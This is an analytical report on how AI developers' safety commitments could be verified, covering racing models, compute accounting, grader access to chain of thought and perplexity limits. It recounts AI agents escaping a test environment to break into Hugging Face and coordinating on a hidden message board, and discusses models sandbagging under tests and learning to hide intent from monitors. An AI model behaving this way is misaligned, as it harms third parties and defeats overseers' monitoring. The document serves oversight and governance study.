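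Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both are exposed to a disaster that would end all profits. In one version, each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed lag, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. If one firm starts racing while its rival keeps to the speed of safety research, its lead grows until the lag ends and the rival races too. Both then move at full speed, so the lead never closes. If safety research moves at half of full speed and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work.

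The result depends on how dangerous racing is:

- At low risk, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace at any lag, because racing pays more than pacing even with the rival racing too.
- At intermediate risk, they can sustain it up to a certain maximum lag, and beyond that the head start is worth more than the peace that the cheat gives up.
- At high risk, they can sustain it at any lag, because each firm prefers the safe pace as long as the other keeps to it, even if nobody would punish a breach.

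The high-risk case is an exception to the second premise, because two firms that expect restraint from each other don't need to check for it. If they expect each other to race, both will race. Detection matters in the intermediate case, where Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by reporting on internal progress, which would shorten the detection lag, possibly to zero.

Gan models detection with a deadline rather than a lag. In his example, the leading country is six months ahead when both pause. If the other secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from learning from the leader and there is less to learn as the gap closes. The leader must therefore discover the breach within 12 months. For each country, Gan values mutual restraint at 2.5, its own successful secret breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. With these values,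 cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

That is enough to deter a calculating rival, but a breakout attempted anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Protecting against a reckless rival as well requires a government to pay for much better monitoring. In Gan's example, neither country would pay for more than about a 49% chance of discovery in the first 12 months, because beyond that point monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

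The deadline also gets closer during the pause, because the number of chips keeps growing. A secret programme that starts after a year of pausing needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and in the example the countries find it too expensive after about 19 months. Halving its price extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates mean little, but the shrinking deadline follows from the growth in computing power.

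The definition of losing also matters. Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, but in his simulation the original leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. If a temporary lead brought little power or money, the countries would have much longer to respond.

Close competitors have less time to detect cheating. If the second country has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two are exactly level and any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring is enough. This is worrying because several AI companies release models of similar ability within weeks of each other.

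Faster checks are the obvious remedy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if verification worked almost in real time, a party that cheated would have to complete its decisive action extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. A party could still try, but most ways of turning an AI lead into power or profit probably take longer.

### Whether the victim would really respond

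A's threat to end the pact deters B only if A would carry it out. In Gan's example, a country that discovers a breach gains by restarting, because it wins back some of its strategic position. But when he uses the much higher risks from his simulation, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leading country would rather stay paused than race. The other country can work this out, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less deadly.

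High danger thus helps cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's model but can undermine it in Gan's. Part of the reason may be that the models make different assumptions about a firm that races alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced firm, so a firm that cheats alone faces as much risk as two racing firms would. In Gan's basic example, a firm racing alone faces half the risk of two. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to the truth for companies whose models are equally likely to go wrong whether or not a rival is racing.

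### More than two developers

If each of five developers in a pact has a 2% chance per period of coming under false suspicion, the pact faces a false alarm in almost 10% of periods. If any alarm ends the pact, the detection probability needed to sustain it at δ = 0.8 rises from 0.25 to about 0.44. Retaliation is also hard to limit to the cheater. If A speeds up because C cheated, A hurts B and D as well, much as a price war hurts every member of a cartel.

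The temptation may grow with the number of companies too. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), adding labs raised the total risk in the cases it calculated, even where each lab put a smaller share of its computing power into making models more capable. Removing the contest to win closed over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between labs that race and labs that follow a common rule.

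Good monitoring makes a pact possible but doesn't bring one about. If A expects B to rush, A will rush too, however well it can watch B. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a race can be stable even where restraint is also stable. The developers would have to agree on restraint, including what counts as an alarm and how long a suspension lasts. Green and Porter assume that the firms in their model agree on such rules explicitly, since rules this complicated are unlikely to arise by themselves. Competition law may keep rival AI companies from discussing such rules.

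## Which safety commitments leave evidence outside the company

The chance that A notices a breach depends largely on what B promised. Suppose B promises to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. An outsider who wants to know whether B kept the promise can ask five questions:

1. Did the act occur? B may have run no tests at all.
2. When? B may have run them after the release.
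3. Was it complete? B may have skipped some tests, tested an earlier version of the model or left out the worst results.
4. Was it done well? The tests may have been too weak to find a danger that was there.
5. Why did B do it? B may have wanted to learn whether the model was safe to release, or only to have something to publish.

An outsider doesn't always need all five answers. If A and B have promised only to publish their results, A can ignore B's motives. Motives matter when the promise is about them, as in a promise to hold a model back on safety grounds, or when A wants to predict what B will do next time.

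### Published results and outside testers

When a developer publishes test results, anyone can see that it did so and when, but outsiders can't see the results it left out. The quality of the testing is also hard to judge, because a model that does badly on a test of weapons knowledge may lack the knowledge, or the testers may have prompted it poorly.

If a company announced its tests in advance, it would be easier to check that its reporting is complete. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that companies state before training which internal and outside teams will test the model, with what support and for how many weeks. Readers could later compare the plan with what happened, though they would still have to rely on the company's account of the internal testing.

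When a developer lets an outsider test its models, the tester can confirm that the test took place and when, but the contract determines what else the tester can disclose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with testers. Testers must keep confidential the outputs of unreleased models, their own work product and the terms of the agreement, and they need OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. Several testers have published reports under these rules. But if a tester publishes nothing, a rival developer cannot tell whether the tester found nothing or was not allowed to publish what it found.

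The quality of testing also depends on how much access testers get. OpenAI normally gives them models that it intends to release, with deeper access when an evaluation needs it. For tests of cyber and biological risks, it has supplied versions with and without safeguards, and it has let several organisations read the model's chain of thought. A model may deliberately do badly when it detects a test, and sometimes only its chain of thought reveals this. Without that access, even a careful tester could reach the wrong conclusion and have no way of knowing.

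Some evidence of the quality of safety testing does reach the public. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outside experts to review its worst-case tests because few outsiders had the equipment to repeat them. OpenAI then published which of the experts' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers can at least see where the experts and the company disagreed.

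Occasionally, outsiders can detect a breach by comparing two public dates. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, contains no safeguards for models at the "critical" level of danger, because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who follow OpenAI's promises, points out that OpenAI has classed its Astra model as critical in cyber operations without updating the framework, which dates from April 2025. OpenAI had announced in August that it would make the update. Outsiders could spot the lapse only because OpenAI published its classification of Astra.

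### What a compute figure proves

Disclosed computing power looks like more solid evidence because it is a number. Belfield proposes that developers report a training run's expected compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), its dates, a description of the data and the abilities they expect the model to have. Researchers know roughly how these quantities rise together, so figures that don't fit would prompt questions.

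This check's weakness is that one company supplies all the figures. A company that understates its compute can also report a shorter period and a smaller dataset to match. Verifying the compute figure therefore requires evidence from outside the company, such as satellite images, which Belfield notes can often reveal a data centre's energy sources.

A made-up example shows the limits of such evidence. B reports that it trained a model with 100 trillion trillion operations. Outsiders estimate from B's power supply that the site holds 100,000 chips, each capable of a thousand trillion operations per second, and that they ran for 90 days. The chips would have performed about 780 trillion trillion operations at full speed, or 260 trillion trillion at a third of full speed. Both estimates are far above B's figure, but B can reply that the chips spent the rest of their time on other experiments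 or on serving customers.

Outsiders can estimate only the maximum compute B could have used. They could tell that a claim of 1,000 trillion trillion operations was too high, but a company bound by a compute limit would want to report too little, and the estimate can't reveal that. Detecting underreporting would require some way of checking what the chips were doing, perhaps through hardware.

### One fifth of OpenAI's computing power

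In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Few safety pledges have included a number, so this one should have been easy to check.

Ten months later the team no longer existed. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from about six anonymous sources that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Kahn wrote that its computing power came through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Five of the sources thought the shortage had worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one thought it had existed from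 the start. Saunders (2024), a former employee, later told a US Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment, but it has since said it is keeping the promise. In July 2024, Senator Brian Schatz (2024) and four colleagues asked the company whether it would still devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research, and if not, what the share was. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. Altman then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (Engadget, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*).

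Both sides could be right about the facts, because the pledge left three things open:

- 20% of what? The original wording covers compute secured by July 2023. The senators asked about OpenAI's computing resources in general, and Altman's post also left out the cut-off date. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and went on to use 1,000 units over the four years. One reading requires 20 units and the other requires 200.
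- By when? One of Kahn's sources complained that nobody had told the team whether to expect 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still make up any shortfall.
- For whom? OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so it had never reserved all the compute for Superalignment. But it had promised the compute for controlling superintelligent AI, and it had described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate. "Safety efforts across the entire company" could include both.

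Most of the records needed to settle this must exist, since managers set compute budgets every quarter and ruled on individual requests. An auditor with access to them could determine how much compute Superalignment received, and so whether Kahn's sources were right. To judge whether OpenAI broke its promise, she would also need to be told which total to divide by and which projects to count.

The public knows what it does because people disclosed it. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares. Departing OpenAI staff had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this and would change the paperwork. A company's employment contracts can thus affect whether evidence of a broken promise gets out, so a rival might well want to ask about them before relying on a promise.

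### "We will prioritise safety research"

A promise to prioritise safety research does not specify a number. It could mean that a company spends more on safety research than on products, which probably no frontier developer does, or that its safety spending rises every year. It could also mean that the safety team gets the chips when it and a product team both need them. The refusals Kahn describes would break the promise on this last reading, but a company could refuse every such request and still increase its safety budget each year.

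People can also disagree about which research is safety research. When Jan Leike, who had led Superalignment with Ilya Sutskever, resigned, he wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered that the company needed to keep "elevating" its safety work. Kahn reads their reply as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing models under development. A company that makes this shift could sincerely believe it had put safety first, while a researcher on the abandoned work would be sure it had not.

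When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit. On "safety and security" issues, the company's directors have a legal duty to consider only its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI may not be complying with this duty, citing incidents over the past year, and adds that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue.

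The contract behind the rule may define the phrase exactly, in which case OpenAI could clear up the doubt by publishing the definition, as Not For Private Gain asks. If the contract leaves the phrase undefined, publication would help much less. Outsiders who haven't seen the contract can't tell whether it defines the phrase.

A vague term can become workable as courts rule on it. Judges routinely decide whether a driver took reasonable care, and past rulings have given that phrase a fairly settled meaning. Rival AI developers have no court or arbitrator building up such rulings about "prioritise", so each company interprets its own promise.

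### When a company holds back a model

Delaying a model's release is one of the few kinds of restraint that outsiders can see, but only if the company had announced a date. The reason for the delay is harder to see. The model might be dangerous or unfinished, or the company might not have enough chips to serve customers, and citing safety sounds better than admitting either of the other two.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of nonprofit directors, can require the company to halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. The public learned of the formal requests only through this lawsuit, which was about something else. As Not For Private Gain notes,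 the public still doesn't know when or why the committee used these powers.

A rival does not always need to know why a developer delayed a release. If developers A and B have each promised to wait ten weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, A needs only the dates to check that B complied. But many promises are conditional, such as a promise to wait until safeguards are ready, and then the length of a delay is little evidence that B kept its promise. Knowing the reason would also help A predict B's behavior, since a delay B chose for safety should make A more confident that B will be careful next time, while one caused by a chip shortage should not.

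### The break-in at Hugging Face

All of these cases assume that the developer knows what it did, but in July 2026 OpenAI did not. During cybersecurity exercises, its agents broke into companies including Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack. The company did not know whose system it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

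OpenAI did not realise either that its own models were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face about the attack that same day, according to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 19 July OpenAI's staff traced an intrusion in their own systems to the cybersecurity exercises. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials they had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies had been investigating the same incident. It told the public on 21 July.

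If OpenAI had assured a rival on 14 July that its agents had attacked nobody, it could have been sincere and wrong. The economic concept of private information doesn't cover this case, because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had all the facts. Hugging Face had evidence of a break-in but didn't know who was responsible, and OpenAI, which had the records of the agents responsible, didn't know about the break-in.

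Some OpenAI staff had known parts of the story much earlier. Not For Private Gain recounts that agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May, and that a team noticed this in May but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed a server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed the exercises three days later. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations.

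None of this left evidence outside OpenAI until the agents attacked someone who noticed. A containment failure that stayed within OpenAI's systems might have remained unknown to everyone, including the company's management. A pact would work poorly here because the earlier calculation of the required detection probability assumes that B weighs the risk and decides to cheat. The threat of punishment could still make B monitor its agents more closely. But it could also discourage monitoring, since a company that suffers only when a breach comes to light has a reason not to search its own logs.

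After the attack, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis could therefore give an independent account of the week of the attack, but not of the two months in which OpenAI had missed the warning signs.

### Three different problems called "unverifiable"

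Outsiders may be unable to verify a promise because the evidence is absent, meaning that even an inspector who could read every company record and interview every employee couldn't find out what happened. This can happen when nobody logged the agents' activity, or when a manager never told anyone her real reason for a decision. A company can prevent some of these gaps by keeping better records, but only for future events.

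If the inspector could easily find the evidence but the public cannot, someone is withholding it. OpenAI's compute budgets and the dates of Kolter's two requests are examples. The remedy is to give the inspector access or publish the evidence, though a company may have legitimate reasons to refuse either, such as trade secrets or security.

If an inspector can read everything and still can't tell whether a company kept its promise, the promise is too vague. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and to be transparent unless disclosure would do commercial harm out of proportion to its benefit to society. Each company decides for itself what is appropriate and what harm is disproportionate. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' promises, argues that companies should distinguish their plans from binding commitments.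 It also suggests conditional commitments, in which a company promises to act if every other frontier developer will, and explains how it could be assured that they will. To write that explanation, the company would have to specify what evidence it would accept.

A promise can have more than one of these problems. OpenAI's 20% pledge is vague about the total, and the company also withholds the figures. OpenAI could easily clarify the wording, but outsiders still couldn't check the pledge without access to the figures.

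Careful reviewers make opposite assumptions when they lack evidence about whether a company kept a commitment. Not For Private Gain rated 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general. It marked five as compliant, including keeping the headquarters in California and posting the company's charter online. It marked eight as "presumed compliant", often because it had seen no sign of a breach. One of these is a duty to meet the attorneys general regularly, although nothing about the meetings is public. Wang and colleagues counted missing evidence against a company, so several of the eight would have scored zero under their rule.

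The third premise of the argument, that rivals notice a breach only where it leaves evidence outside the company, is hard to dispute when taken literally, but the type of act does not determine whether such evidence exists. How OpenAI divides its computing power is an internal decision, yet the public heard about it because about 25 people were on the team and some of them were unhappy. The public learned of the committee's requests because a lawyer could question its chair under oath. Such evidence comes irregularly, and nobody can promise it to a rival in advance. Published results and outside testers given access are more useful to a pact mainly because they provide evidence every time.

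### Ten commitments against the five questions

"Yes" means that someone outside the company would normally have the evidence, even if a contract limits whom they can tell. "Withheld", "absent" and "vague" give the main reason an outsider wouldn't have it. The grades describe ordinary practice up to late 2026, and a company could improve many of them by giving outsiders more access.

| Commitment | Did it occur? | When? | Was it complete? | Was it done well? | Why? |
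|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish test results | Yes | Yes | Withheld | Partly, from the published methods | Withheld or absent |
| Admit an outside tester before release | Yes | Yes | Partly, as far as access goes | Partly, as far as access goes | Withheld or absent |
| Disclose training compute | Yes | Yes | Withheld | Partly, as a ceiling | Withheld or absent |
| Update the safety framework before a model becomes critical | Yes, if the company publishes the model's grade | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Partly, from the text | Withheld or absent |
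| Spend 20% of secured compute on alignment | Withheld, apart from leaks | Vague | Vague and withheld | Withheld | Withheld or absent |
| Prioritise safety research | Vague | Vague | Vague | Vague | Vague |
| Delay a release until safeguards are ready | Yes, if the planned date was public | Yes, on the same condition | Withheld | Vague | Withheld |
| Let a board committee halt releases | Only through testimony | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
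| Never train on the chain of thought | Withheld, or absent until the company looks | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld or absent |
| Keep agents inside their test environment | Only if a victim notices | Partly, from the victim's records | Withheld or absent | Withheld | Absent, if the breach was an accident |

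## Whether internal training choices can be made checkable

Training a model leaves behind code, logs and saved copies, so internal choices produce evidence. The fourth premise holds only in the sense that this evidence normally stays inside the company. Several research groups have worked out what an inspector could learn from it with the right access and tools. Their work is mostly about treaties between states, but inspections under an agreement between developers would take place in the same data centres.

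### How to check a training run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides an inspector's work into two parts. The inspector has to check that a company produced its models in the way it declares and that they have the properties it declares. The inspector also has to check that the company left nothing out of its declaration, either at its known data centres or at hidden ones.

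Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a procedure called compute accounting that combines the two:

1. The data centre keeps a register of the jobs its chips ran.
2. The inspector re-runs parts of some jobs in another data centre, which both sides trust not to leak. If she starts from the same saved model, data and code, she should get the result that the company recorded.
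3. She adds up the chip-hours of the jobs she has confirmed and subtracts them from the total that the site's chips could have supplied.
4. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the site did not host one.

If a site has 10,000 chips, they can supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the confirmed jobs used 20 million, 1.6 million are left, which rules out a secret run that needs 5 million but not one that needs 1 million. An estimate based only on the site's power supply could not have ruled out either run.

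Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers:

- Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do.
- Network taps, devices that both sides have examined, could copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors such as power meters could measure how hard the chips worked, while re-runs on separate machines confirm the declared jobs.
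- Whistleblower programmes could encourage staff to report violations confidentially.
- Inspectors could interview staff and look for contradictions.
- Intelligence agencies could look for violations by their own methods.

In principle, each layer could verify compliance alone once fully developed, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. But Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The layers that rely on people need much less preparation. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are, and how well they lie.

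Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare whole families of agreements. They estimate how well states could verify each one today and after five years of serious effort:

| Type of agreement | Example | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share what is known about AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
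| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, on the same condition | The same |
| Pool resources | Work towards a joint international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect dangerous computations and respond | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Set rules for computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

To verify a promise about training methods, as with other rules for data centres, states would have to install special-purpose hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides have checked and that can process secret data without revealing it. Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Their conclusion that verification is possible is still a forecast about equipment that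 engineers have yet to build and install. The agreement among the three reports is also weaker support than it looks, because Scher co-wrote the Harack report and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that report and Baker's.

### Did a grader see the chain of thought?

In reinforcement learning, the graders that score a model's attempts at tasks are often AI models. A grader that can read the chain of thought may mark an attempt down because the model wrote that it was going to cheat, and the model may then learn to leave such remarks out.

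In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for this stage of training. One is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI describes the guidelines as current best practice and expects them to change, so they are weaker than a commitment. But suppose developers A and B promise each other that no automated grader will see the chain of thought during the reinforcement learning of any model they release. B says it has kept the promise, and A wants an inspector to check.

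A grader sees only what B's software gives it, so the inspector would start with the graders' inputs and the code that assembles them. A program could search all the inputs for the model's reasoning. If B allowed her only a random sample, a small one would often be enough. Redwood Research reports that the grader at fault in OpenAI's lapse scored 1.5% of the attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If that share held for the whole run, a random sample of 200 attempts would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.985²⁰⁰) of including at least one affected attempt. At Anthropic's 8%, 36 attempts would give the same chance. In the earlier example, a pact with no false alarms needed only a 25% chance of detection when δ was 0.8, and 20 attempts at OpenAI's rate would have provided that.

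These figures depend on B keeping honest records. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tamper-proof storage for transcripts, such as accounts in which staff can write each file only once. This would prevent B from editing the records later. B could still record false inputs at the time, but it would have to plan the deception before training began.

To check whether B recorded false inputs, the inspector could re-run a copy of the grader on the recorded inputs and compare the new scores with the recorded ones. If the original grader had secretly read the chain of thought, some scores should differ, but the difference may be tiny. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI found that a grader that saw the chain of thought and one that didn't agreed about as often as two graders that didn't see it and had slightly different instructions.

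An inspector who tolerated mismatches of that size would miss the breach. To catch it, she would need the grader to produce exactly the same score every time, but AI models can give slightly different results on the same input even when nothing has changed. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation. Until inspectors have tested these methods, re-running a grader is a much weaker check on what input it received than it appears to be.

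Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers should review the safety documents for a training run, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The inspector would therefore know whom to interview, and she could question these managers and the engineers who wrote the grading code separately. If B had deliberately broken the promise, everyone she questioned would have to be either unaware of it or lying consistently with the others.

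Interviews are much less useful for finding accidents. Before OpenAI's lapse came to light, Redwood Research had applauded the company for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its training from shaping the chain of thought, and had heard that people there were working hard on this. Those people might well have sincerely told an inspector the same thing. The mistake was found only through a scan of the records.

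A could also look for signs of a breach in the reasoning that B's model writes, if B lets outsiders read it. OpenAI has published datasets and code for measuring monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what a model is doing, although some of the tests use private or restricted data. A low score would not prove a breach, because other training choices can have the same effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in their tasks. In the run that penalised the model for drifting too far from the original model's behaviour, the written reasoning did not match what the model did, while in the run without the penalty it did. Two runs are little evidence of how common this is, but they show that it can happen.

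A good monitorability score would not prove compliance. OpenAI's score stayed fairly constant through the stages of training in which graders had seen the chain of thought, so anyone relying on it would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had kept the chain of thought from its graders.

The same evidence makes it hard to tell whether a breach did any damage. Redwood Research describes a possible case in which a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalizes only those attempts. The model would learn not to mention the wish, and the monitorability score would hardly change. To judge how likely this is, outsiders would need to know how much reinforcement learning the model went through, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the lapse had added about deploying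 the models, but that it would not convince someone who assumed that OpenAI reported selectively. A rival might well assume that. A pact should therefore include a promise about what graders see rather than a promise that the chain of thought will remain honest, because records can show whether the first promise was kept.

Even perfect records of the graders' inputs would leave some ways around the promise. A monitor might read the reasoning and discard suspicious attempts, which could affect training much as a low score would. Or B might let graders read one model's reasoning and then use that model's output to train another, which it releases. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the output of earlier ones. The inspector would therefore have to trace which earlier models were used to train a released model. OpenAI's guidelines would help, since they call for companies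 to track every later use of a misaligned model, including as a grader or a source of training data.

A promise never to reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought could also forbid useful training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons, and monitorability improved in all three. Their method uses no monitor, but the promise would still rule it out because it rewards the chain of thought.

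### What OpenAI's perplexity figures add

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published perplexity figures that the company had previously kept private. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen, and lower is better. The figures are logarithms, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

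The perplexity figures don't directly help check the promise about graders. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Graders are used later, so the figure would be the same whatever they were shown.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models can also make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI concluded that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, so an honest company's monitorability scores may fall from one model to the next. With enough data on perplexity and monitorability, an inspector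 could estimate how large a fall to expect and look more closely at any model whose score fell further. The estimate would be rough, because there are few models and several causes act at once.

Pachocki instead wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI better. Stopping at such a limit is also an internal choice, but in one respect it is easier to check than the promise about graders, because an inspector needs only the finished model and a text to test it on, without reconstructing how the company trained it.

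OpenAI measured its models' perplexity on text from its own internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), so outsiders without that text cannot repeat the test. At least one other company apparently could, since Microsoft said that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same dataset, as reported in HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). Yet Microsoft's AI chief says that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Developers train on different mixtures of data and divide text into tokens differently.

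Pachocki acknowledges, in remarks quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. A company could therefore stop lowering perplexity at the limit and keep improving its models by other means.

A company near the limit would also want its model to look less capable than it is, and it could submit an older one for testing. Scher and Thiergart say that a main difficulty in any test of another party's model is making sure it is the right model. Pachocki's proposal leaves this open. According to Reuters, as cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he had not specified the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

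### Computation that nobody declared

Everything so far concerns training that B admits to. The importance of undeclared training depends on what the developers promised. If A and B agreed not to train any model above a certain size, a hidden data centre could defeat the agreement. Scher and Thiergart think tracking AI chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret sites, because only a few companies make the chips. Even then, many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor small data centres as well.

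The promise about graders is easier to protect, because it covers only models that B releases. If the inspector can trace a released model back through every saved copy to the start of its training, a secret training stage would show up as a gap in the chain of copies. But adjusting a finished model can take far less computing than the original training. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so those methods might miss a short final stage. B could add such a stage undetected just before release, unless the inspector also compares the model that customers use with the last copy in the chain.

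### The price in trade secrets

To check the promise about graders, the inspector would need B's training tasks, its grading code and large amounts of its models' reasoning. A rival could learn a lot from these about how to build a better model. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off, because the openness that would prove a state's compliance may also make it less secure. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection good enough to reassure one side may expose so much about the other side that it is safer without an agreement.

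Two AI companies can hire an auditor they both trust to inspect one of them and report only whether it passed, an option hostile states often lack. This reduces the exposure of company secrets but does not remove it. AI companies worry that outside evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. When METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI for a trial, the researchers could use only devices that stayed in the building, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the published summary.

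Such protections can also make inspection worse. OpenAI temporarily asked the UK's AI Security Institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning of a model under test. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). A model from the same family may have the same blind spots as the one it is checking.

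Better tools could reduce how much B has to reveal. Some AI chips can already run a mutually approved program without showing either side the other's data. Such a program could search B's grader inputs for reasoning text and report only the number of matches. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state. A pact between two companies may not need that much security, although B would keep the chips in its own building and have plenty of skilled engineers who could try to tamper with them.

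Scher and Thiergart also point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. An agreement signed now would have to rely more on people inspecting sensitive material than one signed after years of development, which could rely more on machines that reveal very little. Companies that want checkable promises soon would therefore have to disclose the most secrets. Some may think the disclosure worthwhile. Pachocki wrote that publishing the perplexity figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and the company published them anyway.

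### Choices, research directions and intentions

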